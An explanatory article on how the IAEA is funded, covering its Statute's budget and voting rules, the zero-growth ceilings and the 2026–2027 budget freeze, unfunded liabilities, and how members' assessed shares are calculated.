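# How the IAEA is funded: budget ceilings, voluntary contributions and donor influence

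## Where the IAEA's money comes from

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna with 180 member states. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons (safeguards). Other staff write safety standards, help states protect nuclear and radioactive material against theft and sabotage (nuclear security), and run development projects that use nuclear techniques in fields such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. The agency belongs to the United Nations system but has its own budget and its own founding treaty, the Statute, in force since July 1957.

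The IAEA gets its money through three channels. The first is the regular budget, which members are legally bound to fund. Each member pays an assessed contribution, set by a table of percentages called the scale of assessment. The second is extrabudgetary contributions, which governments and other donors give by choice. The third is the technical cooperation programme, which funds development projects and relies mostly on a voluntary fund with a yearly target. In 2024, assessed contributions made up 58% of revenue and voluntary ones 36%, according to the audited accounts in *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025). Most of the remainder was interest.

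### Who decides

The Director General, who heads the Secretariat (the agency's staff), drafts the budget. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, then submits it to the General Conference, where all members sit. The Conference can approve the budget or send it back with recommendations, but cannot rewrite it. If it does send the budget back, Article XIV.A of the Statute requires the Board to prepare a new one (reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

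The Conference elects 22 members of the Board for two-year terms, with quotas by region, and nearly all of them must stand down from their category when the term ends. The outgoing Board chooses the rest for one-year terms. It picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member of any region not represented among the ten. Article VI doesn't bar it from picking the same states again, so a country with a large nuclear industry can stay on the Board without a break.

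The Board and the Conference settle most questions by simple majority, with one vote per member, but Article XIV.H requires two-thirds of those present and voting for all "financial questions" in the Conference and for the amount of the budget in the Board. If all 35 governors vote, a budget needs 24 votes to pass and 12 can block it. If all 180 members vote in the Conference, 61 can block it.

The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget but has one vote, like every other member. Because a budget needs a two-thirds majority, large contributors can't pass one by themselves, but a dozen of them on the Board can block it, as can a dozen developing countries. This makes it easier to hold the budget down than to raise it, since blocking an increase takes only slightly more than a third of the votes.

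A government that blocks a draft budget puts the whole agency's funding at risk, because the Statute has no rule for carrying over last year's budget if no draft wins a two-thirds majority. This helps explain why members often go along with budgets they dislike. In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the Board's budget committee that budgets frozen in cash terms "will not be sustainable over time", but in the same statement it backed the frozen draft for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus".

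In the Board, the two-thirds rule covers only the amount of the budget. The Board can accept a voluntary contribution by a simple majority, unless it has chosen to require two-thirds for such decisions, as Article VI.E allows. A third of the governors can therefore keep an activity out of the compulsory budget but still be unable to stop donors from paying for it.

Members go through the budget process every year because Article XIV.A calls for annual estimates, although the Secretariat plans its programme two years at a time. An amendment to allow two-year budgets must be accepted by two-thirds of members. By July 2023, only 61 of the then 178 members had accepted it, the IAEA reported in *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024). The second-year budget in each two-year plan is therefore only preliminary when members first see it, and they can reopen it.

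### What members must pay for

Article XIV.B sorts the agency's spending into two classes, and the difference between them still shapes its finances.

The Statute's term for the first class is "administrative expenses", which is a misleading label, since it takes in much more than administration. It includes staff, meetings, the preparation of projects and the distribution of information. It also includes the cost of applying safeguards. Under Article XIV.D the Board divides all of this among the members according to a scale that the General Conference fixes, guided by the principles that the United Nations uses for its own budget. Inspections therefore rest, in law, on money that members owe. (The Board first deducts whatever it can recover from states under particular safeguards agreements, but this is small: the Secretariat expects about €1.5 million in 2026.)

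The other class consists of the materials, equipment, facilities and services that the agency supplies to its members. The founders imagined the IAEA partly as a supplier that would store and distribute nuclear material, and Article XIV.E requires the Board to draw up a list of charges for this. Recipients were to pay, with voluntary contributions covering part of the cost, and members owe no assessed contributions for any of it.

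Assessed contributions pay the staff who prepare and manage technical cooperation projects, at €31.1 million in the 2026 budget. The projects themselves, including equipment, experts and training, depend mainly on voluntary contributions.

Article XIV.G lets the Board accept gifts under rules that the General Conference approves. Under those rules, the agency may accept money from governments, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental sources. The Director General may place it in the agency's General Fund if donors offer it "without limitation as to use", in the words of the IAEA's financial regulations.

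Many donors earmark their contributions, meaning they require the money to go to a named purpose, project or country. Under Article IX.J of the Statute, a member that supplies nuclear material has no right to choose the project that will use it, but the Statute has no equivalent rule for money. Article XIV.F puts voluntary contributions into a general fund for the Board to use with the Conference's approval, so the drafters seem to have expected donors to let the members decide collectively how to spend them.

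In its accounts, the IAEA broke down the 2024 fall in voluntary contributions by purpose. Contributions fell by €23.2 million for assistance to Ukraine, €10.6 million for the cancer-care initiative Rays of Hope and €4.2 million for the Nuclear Security Fund, but rose by €6.9 million for the food programme Atoms4Food. Donors' priorities had changed, and the agency could not simply move money between causes to make up the shortfalls.

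### The plan for 2026

In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA put the resources it needs for 2026 at €758.9 million.

| Channel | € million | Share of total | Nature of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | 442.1 | 58% | Members owe nearly all of it |
| Unfunded activities | 187.6 | 25% | The IAEA hopes donors will give it |
| Technical cooperation programme | 129.1 | 17% | Mostly voluntary, with a yearly target |

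The regular budget has an operational part of €436.1 million and a capital part of €6.0 million for buildings, laboratories and computer systems. Members' assessed contributions cover €439.0 million of the total, and interest and travel rebates bring in the other €3.1 million.

These headline figures assume that one euro equals one US dollar, but the actual rate is rarely one to one. The Secretariat bills members partly in dollars (about $61 million of the operational budget) because some of its costs are in dollars. It converts that part at the year's actual average rate. At $1.10 to the euro, the operational budget would come to €430.6 million, with no change in what it can buy. This is one reason the accounts show smaller sums than the budget documents.

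"Unfunded" work is the part of the approved programme that the regular budget does not pay for and for which the IAEA seeks extrabudgetary money. For 2026 it comprises €159.4 million of operational work and €28.2 million of capital projects. The IAEA had none of this money when members approved the plan. The €758.9 million figure therefore overstates the income the agency could count on, because no donor had yet promised about a quarter of it.

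The technical cooperation figure combines €92.1 million of core project funding, €2.0 million that recipient countries contribute towards their own projects, and €35.0 million of extrabudgetary gifts. The core money comes mainly from the Technical Cooperation Fund, for which members set a voluntary target of €98 million. The Secretariat plans on receiving 94% of that target, which allows for some members not paying.

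In 2024 the agency's total revenue was €724.1 million, of which €258.6 million came from voluntary contributions. About €10 million of these were in kind, mostly the free use of premises in Austria and Monaco. Assessed contributions rose by 2% that year, in line with the approved budget. The Group of 77 (2026), the main negotiating group of developing countries, reports that voluntary contributions fell by a further 5.1% in 2025 and made up 34.7% of a total of €708.2 million. That is roughly €246 million, 16% less than the €293 million contributed in 2023.

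Those voluntary totals include the Technical Cooperation Fund. The closest match for the "unfunded" line is the Extrabudgetary Programme Fund, which took in €147.1 million in 2024, separate from €38.6 million in extrabudgetary money for technical cooperation. If donors gave the programme fund €147.1 million in 2026, about €40 million of the unfunded work would still lack funding. This is a rough estimate because the years differ and the fund's income includes interest.

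### Where the money goes

The IAEA divides its work into six major programmes. Nuclear verification, which is mainly safeguards, receives 39% of the operational regular budget, but its share is different when the other two funding channels are included. The figures below, again for 2026 and in € million, include capital spending.

| Major programme | Regular budget | Unfunded | Technical cooperation | Total |
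|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 | 24.2 | 19.3 | 91.3 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 49.2 | 28.6 | 75.0 | 152.8 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 43.1 | 62.0 | 34.1 | 139.1 |
| Nuclear verification | 172.4 | 51.3 | none | 223.7 |
| Policy, management and administration | 98.1 | 18.6 | 0.7 | 117.3 |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.7 | 3.0 | none | 34.6 |

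Verification has the most secure funding, with 77% of its planned resources in the regular budget. The share for safety and security is 31%, and the agency has to ask donors for more money for that programme than members owe. Nuclear techniques for development get 11% of the operational regular budget but 20% of all planned resources, because many technical cooperation projects fall in that field. Verification is the largest programme by either measure, but its share drops from 39% of the operational regular budget to 29% of all planned resources, while safety and security moves up from fifth place to third.

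Most of the regular budget goes to staff, whose salaries and benefits come to €324.1 million in 2026. That is 74% of the operational part, just below a 75% cap that the Director General set himself. The Vienna office complex takes another 8%, contractual services 6%, and equipment and travel 4% each. This leaves little the agency can cut quickly. It also doesn't fully control what it pays staff. In 2024 it attributed higher staff costs partly to increases in pay and pensionable salaries mandated by the International Civil Service Commission, the UN system's pay body.

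### Zero real growth and zero nominal growth

Most arguments about the size of the regular budget turn on two rules with confusingly similar names.

Under zero real growth, the budget rises each year by an allowance for rising prices and by nothing else, so its purchasing power stays the same. Under zero nominal growth, the budget stays the same in cash, and its purchasing power falls with inflation. Take a budget of 100 and inflation of 3% a year:

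| | Cash budget, zero real growth | What it buys | Cash budget, zero nominal growth | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 103.0 | 100 | 100 | 97.1 |
| After 5 years | 115.9 | 100 | 100 | 86.3 |
| After 10 years | 134.4 | 100 | 100 | 74.4 |

One year of zero nominal growth has little noticeable effect. At 3% annual inflation, however, ten years of it reduce what the budget can buy by about a quarter, and reversing that in one step would require a 34% increase. If members freeze the cash budget for just one year and then return to zero real growth, the budget stays 3% lower in real terms unless they vote to restore the loss.

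The 2025 regular budget had zero real growth, rising only by an allowance for inflation that the IAEA calls the price adjustment. The Secretariat calculated it by adding a correction factor of 0.1% to the 2.1% inflation that forecasters polled by the European Central Bank expected for the euro area. The resulting 2.2% increase came to €9.5 million and brought the regular budget to €442.1 million. The 2026 budget is the same size because members agreed in 2025 to drop the price adjustment for the next two years.

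Even with zero real growth, the budget can fall short of the agency's needs. It is adjusted for consumer prices, but the agency's costs can rise faster because it buys different things from consumers. For 2025 the Secretariat expected exceptionally high energy prices for its offices and laboratories to add about €4.8 million a year, some 1.1% of the regular budget, and the Director General decided to cover this through savings elsewhere. The adjustment also doesn't account for growth in the agency's work. Twenty countries have joined in the past ten years, and the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is at a record high.

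Zero nominal growth squeezes the IAEA more than the headline inflation rate suggests, because staff costs take up most of the operational budget. If staff costs rise by 3% while the budget stays at €436.1 million, the extra €9.7 million has to come from the €112 million left for everything else. That means cutting travel, equipment, contracts and training by almost 9%. Otherwise, the IAEA has to employ fewer people or ask donors to pay for staff.

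### Running short of cash

After members approve the budget, they still have to pay their contributions. These are due within thirty days of the Director General's request or on the first day of the financial year, whichever is later, as the IAEA reminded members when it set out the scale of contributions for 2026. Many members pay late. To cover expenses until the money arrives, the agency has a cash reserve, the Working Capital Fund, which members fund through advances.

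The reserve of €15.21 million would last for twelve or thirteen days, since the regular budget costs about €36.8 million in an average month. The IAEA calls this "a significant risk to the Agency". The Director General may also draw on the reserve for projects that the Board has approved but not budgeted for, up to €500,000 at a time. The EU (2026) said in its statement on the 2025 accounts that members' unpaid contributions to the regular budget had reached €124.2 million, about eight times the reserve. The Secretariat has proposed raising the reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, which would more than double it. The EU supports the idea, and members are to discuss how to carry it out in 2027.

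In principle, the IAEA can borrow under Article XIV.G, which lets the Board take out loans within limits that the Conference approves. Members are not liable for these loans, so a lender could seek repayment only from the agency itself.

Under Article XIX.A of the Statute, a member loses its vote once its arrears equal or exceed the contributions due from it for the preceding two years. A state whose contribution is €1 million a year would lose its vote when its arrears reached €2 million. The General Conference can still let the member vote if it accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

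This sanction takes effect slowly. A member can run more than a year behind and keep its vote. One that pays every bill in full but eleven months late never comes near the threshold, although the agency has to get through most of each year without that member's money. A state that withdraws from the agency still owes its contribution for that year. The penalty applies only to contributions that are due, so a government keeps its vote even if it gives nothing to the Technical Cooperation Fund or stops paying for a programme that has come to depend on its money.

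## Zero real growth and zero nominal growth from the 1980s to 2027

The IAEA's Statute does not limit the regular budget. The ceiling is a policy of the governments that pay most of that budget, and they applied it to the whole United Nations system. In the 1980s, as UN budgets kept rising, Western governments began to insist on zero real growth to force savings. In most years since 1985, IAEA members have let the regular budget rise only to cover inflation, according to *What Price Nuclear Governance?* (Findlay, 2016). Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, studied the agency's finances through its budget papers and interviews with officials and diplomats.

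### The Geneva Group

The governments that defend the ceiling most firmly tend to belong to the Geneva Group, an informal group formed in 1964 whose members each contribute more than 1% of the UN budget. The group sees itself as a check on waste. In 2016 it had seventeen members: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom and the United States chair it permanently.

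Members of the Geneva Group coordinate what each will say in IAEA meetings, but they don't speak as a bloc. Sometimes they lobby the Secretariat or other governments together. While drafting the budget, the Secretariat meets both the group and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries. Argentina and Brazil are outside the Geneva Group but often take a hard line on the budget too.

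Members of the group have disagreed about what counts as growth. The United States has long suggested, depending on the administration in office, that money the agency needs for its statutory duties, above all safeguards, should not count as "real growth". If a country opened several new reactors and inspecting them cost an extra €3 million a year, members could add that sum to the budget under the American reading without breaking the ceiling. Canada, Japan and others have held that the budget may rise only for inflation, so the Secretariat would have to find the money by cutting other work. They argued that the agency still had inefficiencies to correct before it could ask for more, and Findlay thinks their argument had some merit.

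Governments also have domestic reasons to resist increases. A country's money for the IAEA may come from its foreign ministry, energy department or aid budget, and sometimes from several competing ministries. A diplomat in Vienna who favours a larger budget may therefore have to persuade several departments at home, none of whose main concern is the agency.

For a long time the IAEA's budget was less tightly limited than those of some other UN bodies, which were held to zero nominal growth. A 1999 agreement between US senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden called for zero nominal growth at the UN but excluded the IAEA. Many IAEA members called for zero nominal growth there too at various times, and in 2025 the membership agreed to it.

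### More members and more material

The agency had 145 members in September 2008, according to a news report quoted in NEI Nuclear Notes' *Hat in Hand* (2008), and 181 by September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Participates in Global Nuclear Forum in Vienna*. The amount of material and the number of sites that inspectors have to check have grown much faster than the membership. Findlay takes his figures for both from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the energy department.

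| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Member states | 145 to 181 | 2008 to 2026 |
| Facilities under safeguards | More than tripled | About 25 years, US estimate |
| Highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium under safeguards | Rose sixfold | About 25 years, US estimate |
| States with an additional protocol (an agreement that gives inspectors wider access) in force | 1 to 127 | 1997 to 2015 |
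| Inspectors | Steady at around 250 | Several years to 2016 |
| Regular budget, in cash | €359.3 million to €442.1 million | 2016 to 2026 |

The regular budget grew by 23% in cash over those ten years, or about 2.1% a year, before any allowance for inflation.

A new member adds to the agency's work but provides almost no extra money. The scale of assessment divides a fixed total, so a newcomer's contribution reduces what the others pay without increasing the budget. Nearly all the states that joined in the years before 2016 were small and poor, and they wanted help with safety, security and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Those that belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also need a safeguards agreement, even if they have little or no nuclear material.

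Tripling the number of facilities doesn't necessarily triple the cost of inspection. The number of inspectors stayed flat partly because remote cameras and other monitoring devices now do some of their work. Over the same years, the Secretariat took on more analysts. It also expected to save money by inspecting less intensively in states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work, but the IAEA's external auditor reported in 2011 that the agency couldn't demonstrate these savings "in hard figures". A study sponsored by the US energy department in 2010 projected safeguards costs up to 2030 and concluded that the duties of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards would quickly outgrow its resources unless the regular budget rose significantly.

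A flat budget also leaves few people to spare in an emergency. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 damaged the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the agency staffed its emergency centre around the clock for 54 days. Findlay wrote in *Sustaining the nuclear watchdog with a grand budgetary bargain* (2016) that about 200 people left their normal work to help.

### Asking for more

Before ElBaradei's campaign of 2007 to 2009, the main exception to the ceiling was a one-off 10% increase that members agreed in 2003 and phased in over four years. In 2007 he asked for 22% more for 2008–2009. The Board refused even a 4.6% rise for 2008 and approved 2.8%, which was only the average price adjustment. ElBaradei warned that the agency's safeguards function was being "eroded over time".

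ElBaradei then looked for outside support. In a background paper for a Commission of Eminent Persons, which reported in 2008 on the agency's role up to 2020, he asked for "a significant increase in funding" and criticised the agency's heavy reliance on voluntary contributions. The commission agreed and called for the regular budget to rise by about €50 million a year in real terms for several years. Seven increases of that size would have added €350 million, nearly as much as the whole regular budget for 2016.

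But the commission did not check the agency's estimate of its needs. It recommended a detailed review of the budget and workload, which gave sceptical governments a reason to wait. An international commission on non-proliferation and disarmament, led by Australia and Japan, endorsed the call in 2009, also without conducting its own inquiry.

ElBaradei took his case to the General Conference in September 2008, during the banking crisis. He told members it would be "a tragedy of epic proportions" if they failed to act for lack of resources until after a nuclear disaster. Even NEI Nuclear Notes, a blog of the American nuclear industry's trade association, said it was the wrong time to start raising funds.

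In 2009, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei asked for an 11% increase in his last budget before he retired. Ten member states signed a letter of protest. Findlay names eight of them: Austria, Canada, Greece, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Spain and the United Kingdom. All but Austria and Greece appear in Findlay's 2016 list of the Geneva Group. Japan signed even though the commission it led with Australia called that same year for a significantly larger budget with no zero-growth constraint.

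The United States did not sign. The Obama administration had just taken office and was willing to approve an increase of more than 5%. The Board's chair appointed the Romanian ambassador, Cornel Feruta, to find a compromise, and after long negotiations members agreed on 2.7% real growth plus 2.7% for price increases. The 5.4% total was about half of ElBaradei's request and close to what the United States had been willing to accept.

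Blocking the budget takes twelve votes, so the ten protesters could not have done it by themselves, even if all of them had sat on the Board. But they did not need to win a vote, because their letter showed that members were divided, and members settled the matter by negotiation.

Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009, again asked for an 11% increase in his first budget. The Secretariat had prepared that budget under ElBaradei, and Amano reportedly did not think of it as his own. Several Western governments clashed with Marietta Rasi of Finland, whom the Board's chair had put in charge of the negotiations. Amano got a 3% increase, and he asked for smaller increases from then on.

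| Budget | What the Director General asked for | What members approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22% for 2008–2009 | 2.8%, all for prices |
| 2010 | 11% | 5.4%, half of it for prices |
| 2011 | 11% | 3%, including 1 point for prices |
| 2012 | Just over 5% | 2.1%, including 1.1 points for prices |
| 2016 | 1.7% | 1.5%, including 0.1 points for prices |
| 2025 | 2.2%, all for prices | 2.2% |
| 2026 | 3.8%, all for prices | Nothing |

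The ceiling allowed some growth. The 2010, 2011 and 2012 budgets grew by almost 6% in total in real terms, though this was small compared with what the commission wanted. Over time, Directors General stopped asking for increases above the ceiling. By 2015 the gap between requested and approved growth was 0.2 percentage points. For 2025 the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, requested only zero real growth, so negotiations could only end at the ceiling or below it. He described zero real growth in the IAEA's budget document as his "earlier stated position".

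In 2013 the United States, normally among the more generous members of the Geneva Group, refused to let the IAEA's budget rise even with inflation. Congress had imposed automatic spending cuts at home, and American diplomats sought the same restraint in Vienna. Other members waited until Washington changed its position in July, then settled the budget within weeks. Findlay calls this the only time the US delegation was stricter than its partners in the group.

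### What thirty years of the ceiling did

Contributors who defended zero real growth could cite the agency's very good reputation. In 2004 a high-level panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General called the IAEA "an extraordinary bargain". In 2006 the US Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal spending, rated it "100 percent value-for-money". The Joint Inspection Unit, an oversight body for the UN system, reported in 2012 that member states were broadly satisfied with how the agency was run, and it credited zero real growth with providing a "stimulus towards striving for efficiency gains and continuous reform".

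Canada used the budget ceiling as an argument for results-based management, which ties spending to stated aims and measures whether the agency meets them. With Canadian support, Amano adopted an idea from the Japanese civil service in which each department had to cut its budget by 5% and departments then bid for the savings to start new projects. This let the agency move money to new work without increasing its total budget.

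Members had also complained for years that the Secretariat gave little evidence to support its budget requests. A flat rule is a crude but understandable response when an organisation asks for 22% more and can't show in detail what the money is for. From the 2012–2013 budget onwards, the Secretariat made its budget documents shorter and clearer, and it later began briefing members earlier.

It's hard to say how much the ceiling contributed to the agency's reputation, because both the 2004 panel and the 2006 American rating date from the years when members were phasing in the one large increase. The Joint Inspection Unit found benefits in zero real growth, but wrote that it had "to some extent" kept the agency from investing properly in infrastructure, systems and technology. The IAEA was spending about 0.6% of its annual budget on staff training, while many other UN organisations typically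 spent around 1%.

The damage from a flat budget takes years to show, because an organisation postpones whatever it can do without for another year. The clearest case is the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, where scientists analyse samples that inspectors collect and work on farming and medicine. The agency had built the laboratories in the 1960s and had never renovated them, and they eventually fell short of its own safety and security recommendations. The agency also kept postponing upgrades to its computer systems.

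In 2012 Christopher Toomey and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, wrote that zero real growth was not a "sustainable model" for the regular budget and had hurt capital investment, crisis response and technical cooperation. Yet they declined to recommend more money until the agency had completed its reforms, because they thought savings might bring the budget back into line with the agency's needs. Findlay opposes the ceiling more firmly. He accepts that it made the agency leaner, but calls it a blunt instrument, since managers may respond by trimming everything a little without changing any priorities. He thinks this happened at the IAEA, where members find it hard to agree on which tasks matter least.

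The laboratories also show how the agency could get money despite the ceiling. The Secretariat worked out what a modern site would cost and took diplomats, parliamentarians and experts around the old one. The US senator Richard Lugar was appalled by what he saw and backed the project. In 2009 the Secretariat presented a long-term investment plan, and the Board set up a fund to pay for it. A new laboratory for nuclear material opened in September 2013, on time and within budget. Findlay concludes that asking for a stated sum to fix a specific problem, with a visible result, works much better than asking for a bigger overall budget.

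Raising money from donors has its limits. The agency needed €31 million to renovate its laboratories for farming, medicine and other peaceful uses, and planned to raise €20.6 million of it from donors by the end of June 2015. By July it had raised €8.3 million. Donor funding is also better suited to buildings and equipment, which are one-time expenses. A tour of an office is less likely to persuade donors to pay analysts' salaries for twenty years.

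### From zero real growth to a freeze

High inflation after the pandemic exposed a weakness in zero real growth. The Secretariat bases the price adjustment on forecasts, so a budget with zero real growth on paper loses purchasing power if prices rise faster than expected. Members approved a revised budget for 2023 for this reason, in a year when the agency also ran short of cash. The IAEA says the revision "partially" eased the effect of high inflation on its programmes, which means the budget still fell short of zero real growth in practice.

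Two years later, members made the opposite decision. The Secretariat proposed zero real growth for 2026 and 2027, with a price adjustment of 3.8% a year, but in the 2025 negotiations members agreed on zero nominal growth and dropped the adjustment for both years. The effect on the regular budget, in € million, is as follows.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero real growth at 3.8% a year | 458.9 | 476.3 | 935.2 |
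| Zero nominal growth | 442.1 | 442.1 | 884.2 |
| Difference | 16.8 | 34.2 | 51.0 |

The gap in 2027 is about twice as large as in 2026 because the agency will by then have gone without two adjustments. The 3.8% adjustment for 2027 would also have applied to a base that had already risen in 2026, adding another €0.6 million. The total matches the €51.0 million reduction the IAEA reports. By 2027 the budget is 7.2% smaller than under the original proposal.

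The 7.2% loss of purchasing power by 2027 is based on the Secretariat's estimate that the agency's costs would rise by 3.8% a year. If they rose by only 2% a year, the loss would still be 3.9%.

The cut is easy to miss in the agency's own tables because they show the same number for 2025 and 2026. All figures are in "2026 prices", which the IAEA defines as equal to 2025 prices because of the freeze.

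The IAEA attributes the freeze to financial constraints on its member states and does not name the governments that insisted on it. Governments were also demanding savings at the UN, whose members negotiated its 2026 budget from October to December 2025. Proposed staff reductions were among the most disputed points. *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, from IISD, describes the resulting cuts.

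The 2027 budget still needed separate approval. The Secretariat's draft kept the freeze, at €442.1 million. Members discussed it in February and May 2026, and it was on the agenda of the General Conference that September. Members were also dealing with a cash shortage at the time. Grossi had warned in June that it could cause the agency to fail to meet its legal obligations, as reported in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*.

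### What the freeze squeezes out

The 2027 draft keeps the programme that members approved in 2025, which gives each of the six major programmes the same sum in 2026 and 2027. The operational budget for nuclear verification, for example, stays at €171.4 million. If the Secretariat had spread the price adjustment evenly, verification would have had €6.5 million more in 2026 and €13.3 million more in 2027. Members did not cancel specific projects to match the lower budget, so managers have to absorb the difference within each programme.

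The Secretariat has been saving money by making fewer and shorter trips, sending fewer people on them, and using artificial intelligence to speed up administrative work. The IAEA counts €4.4 million of efficiency savings for 2026 and 2027, about 9% of the €51.0 million that members took out. The actual relief is smaller, because the agency had already planned to spend the savings on meeting new demand.

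Developing countries worry about who will lose out from the savings. In February 2026 the Group of 77 and China (G-77 and China 2026) asked for more information on the effects of these measures and insisted that they must not reduce technical cooperation or keep experts from developing countries out of the agency's activities. The concern is plausible, since a cap on the number of participants most affects experts whose governments can't pay for their tickets.

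Investment in buildings, laboratories and computer systems is easier to postpone than salaries, and the regular budget provides very little for it. The capital part of that budget was €8 million in 2016 and is €6.0 million a year for 2026 and 2027, or €12.0 million in total. Another €59.6 million of capital work over those two years has no funding and can go ahead only if donors pay. Other facilities could therefore suffer some of the neglect that ruined the old laboratories.

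Across the whole programme, the unfunded part comes to €187.6 million for 2026 and €183.9 million for 2027, a little over 40% of the regular budget in each year. In its plan for 2016, the agency expected €50 million in extrabudgetary contributions outside technical cooperation, about 14% of the regular budget. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2016 figure included only money the Secretariat thought it would probably receive and be able to spend, whereas the figures for 2026 and 2027 include everything it would like donors to fund. Even in 2016 some needs were unfunded, such as replacing 200 to 250 old surveillance cameras at a cost of about €7 million. Part of the apparent increase therefore comes from a change in what the agency counts. The G-77 and China nevertheless noted a rise in the unfunded component of the 2027 draft and asked the Secretariat to make sure that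 its fundraising for other work didn't draw money away from technical cooperation.

### Health insurance for retired staff

A limit on each year's budget does not limit what the agency will owe later. IAEA staff earn a right to health insurance after they retire, and the agency pays part of the cost. The agency has not set money aside for this as the entitlements build up, so accountants record their value as an unfunded liability, a debt with no assets to match it.

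In its report on 2014, the external auditor put the unfunded liabilities for retirees' health insurance and other post-employment benefits at €275.31 million, 39% more than a year earlier and more than three-quarters of a year's regular budget. Such liabilities can change greatly even when staffing does not, because they depend on assumptions about interest rates, medical costs and life expectancy. The auditor noted that they had pushed the combined net assets of the regular budget and the Working Capital Fund below zero, and it repeatedly urged the agency to adopt a long-term plan for funding them.

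The Secretariat raised the problem with the Board several times, but Findlay wrote in 2016 that the Board "appears to be in denial" about it. A budget ceiling gives members a strong incentive to wait. If they put €10 million a year into a reserve without raising the budget, the agency has to cut €10 million of work now to pay bills that will fall due long after the present governors have left Vienna. Findlay therefore wanted members to approve a contribution for this purpose alone, on top of the normal budget.

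Ten years on, the agency still lacks a permanent funding arrangement. Grossi has adopted measures to contain the cost of the insurance. In May 2026 the EU said that the agency had extended them significantly and that they would slow the growth of a liability that "was set to increase significantly". The EU was still waiting for the Secretariat's proposals on how to fund the rest, and it hoped the savings wouldn't make it harder to recruit and keep good staff. The agency competes with the nuclear industry and national laboratories for specialists, so cheaper benefits may lead some to work elsewhere.

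### Who still defends the freeze

The EU's criticism of the freeze carries particular weight because Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, all EU members, were in the Geneva Group when Findlay listed its members. In a May 2026 statement that all seven joined, the EU described consecutive frozen budgets as real cuts with "cumulative effects". It argued that safeguards agreements give the agency legal duties, and that the agency will probably need more money to fulfil them as the amount of nuclear material grows.

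This is close to the old American argument that safeguards should be exempt from the ceiling. But the EU still backed the frozen draft and called for further savings. Like many other governments, its members think the agency needs more money but would rather not be the ones to insist on it.

The Group of 77 reached a similar position for different reasons. In February 2026 the G-77 and China described the two-year budget as "the product of significant compromise" and said that both the regular budget and technical cooperation funding were below what they considered necessary. They called the second year without a price adjustment "another reduction of 3.8%", a complaint repeated in May (G-77 and China, 2026). They didn't threaten to block the draft. They mainly wanted to protect the formula that members use to adjust the budget for prices, so they put on record that the freeze set no precedent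 against it.

The argument that a budget limit imposes discipline is much weaker for a freeze than it was for zero real growth. Managers who get an allowance for inflation need savings only to do something new, but under a freeze they need savings just to keep doing the same work. The €4.4 million in savings that the Secretariat has identified suggests that there aren't enough easy ones left. Contributors can fairly answer that governments are cutting their own ministries and that an international agency can't expect to be spared. But that argument is about what governments can afford, and it doesn't show that the agency can do its work for less.

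The next chance to reverse the cut is the budget for 2028 and 2029, which the Secretariat would normally start to prepare towards the end of 2026. A return to zero real growth would not recover the €34.2 million a year that the agency will have lost by 2027. Members would have to raise the budget by 7.7% to restore that amount in one step, before accounting for price rises in 2028. The largest single-year increase they approved in the disputes of 2007 to 2015 was the 5.4% of 2010.

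## How the bill is divided and the bargain of 2003

If members restored the €34.2 million that the freeze cuts from the 2027 budget, the United States would owe about €8.6 million more a year, China €6.6 million, Japan €2.3 million and Grenada about €340. Each country's share comes from the scale of assessment, which the General Conference adopts every year. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) explains the method for 2026, and the French edition, *Barème des quotes-parts pour les contributions des États Membres au budget ordinaire* (2025), lists what each country owes.

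### From UN rates to IAEA bills

The IAEA starts from the percentages that countries pay towards the UN's regular budget, rather than measuring its members' wealth itself. The UN sets these percentages for three years at a time to reflect each country's capacity to pay, with a maximum of 22% and a minimum of 0.001%. The IAEA uses the previous year's UN scale, so its bills for 2026 follow the UN rates for 2025.

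The UN rates of the IAEA's 180 members add up to 99.965%, because the UN members outside the agency nearly all have tiny rates. If membership were the only difference, the Secretariat could raise every rate by a few hundredths of one percent and stop there. But the United States pays 22% at the UN and 25% at the IAEA, which leaves less for everyone else. The calculation for 2026 goes as follows:

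1. Set the largest payer, the United States, at 25%.
2. Leave the 21 members with the lowest UN rate at 0.001% each, or 0.021% together.
3. The other 158 members must then cover 74.979% of the bill. Their UN rates add up to 77.944%.
4. Multiply each of those 158 rates by 74.979 ÷ 77.944, which is 0.9619599.

The result is a member's base rate. Germany, for example, goes from 5.692% at the UN to 5.475% at the IAEA.

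The Secretariat then splits the money it has to collect into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else. The safeguards part covers the whole nuclear verification programme, including €1.0 million of capital spending. Every member pays its base rate towards the non-safeguards part, but some poorer members still pay less than theirs towards safeguards.

Take a state with a UN rate of exactly 1%:

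| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% × 0.9619599 | 0.962% |
| Everything except safeguards | 0.962% of €266.6 million | €2.56 million |
| Safeguards at the full rate | 0.962% of €172.4 million | €1.66 million |
| Total at the full rate | | €4.22 million |
| Safeguards with the remaining discount | 88% of €1.66 million | €1.46 million |
| Total with the discount | | €4.02 million |

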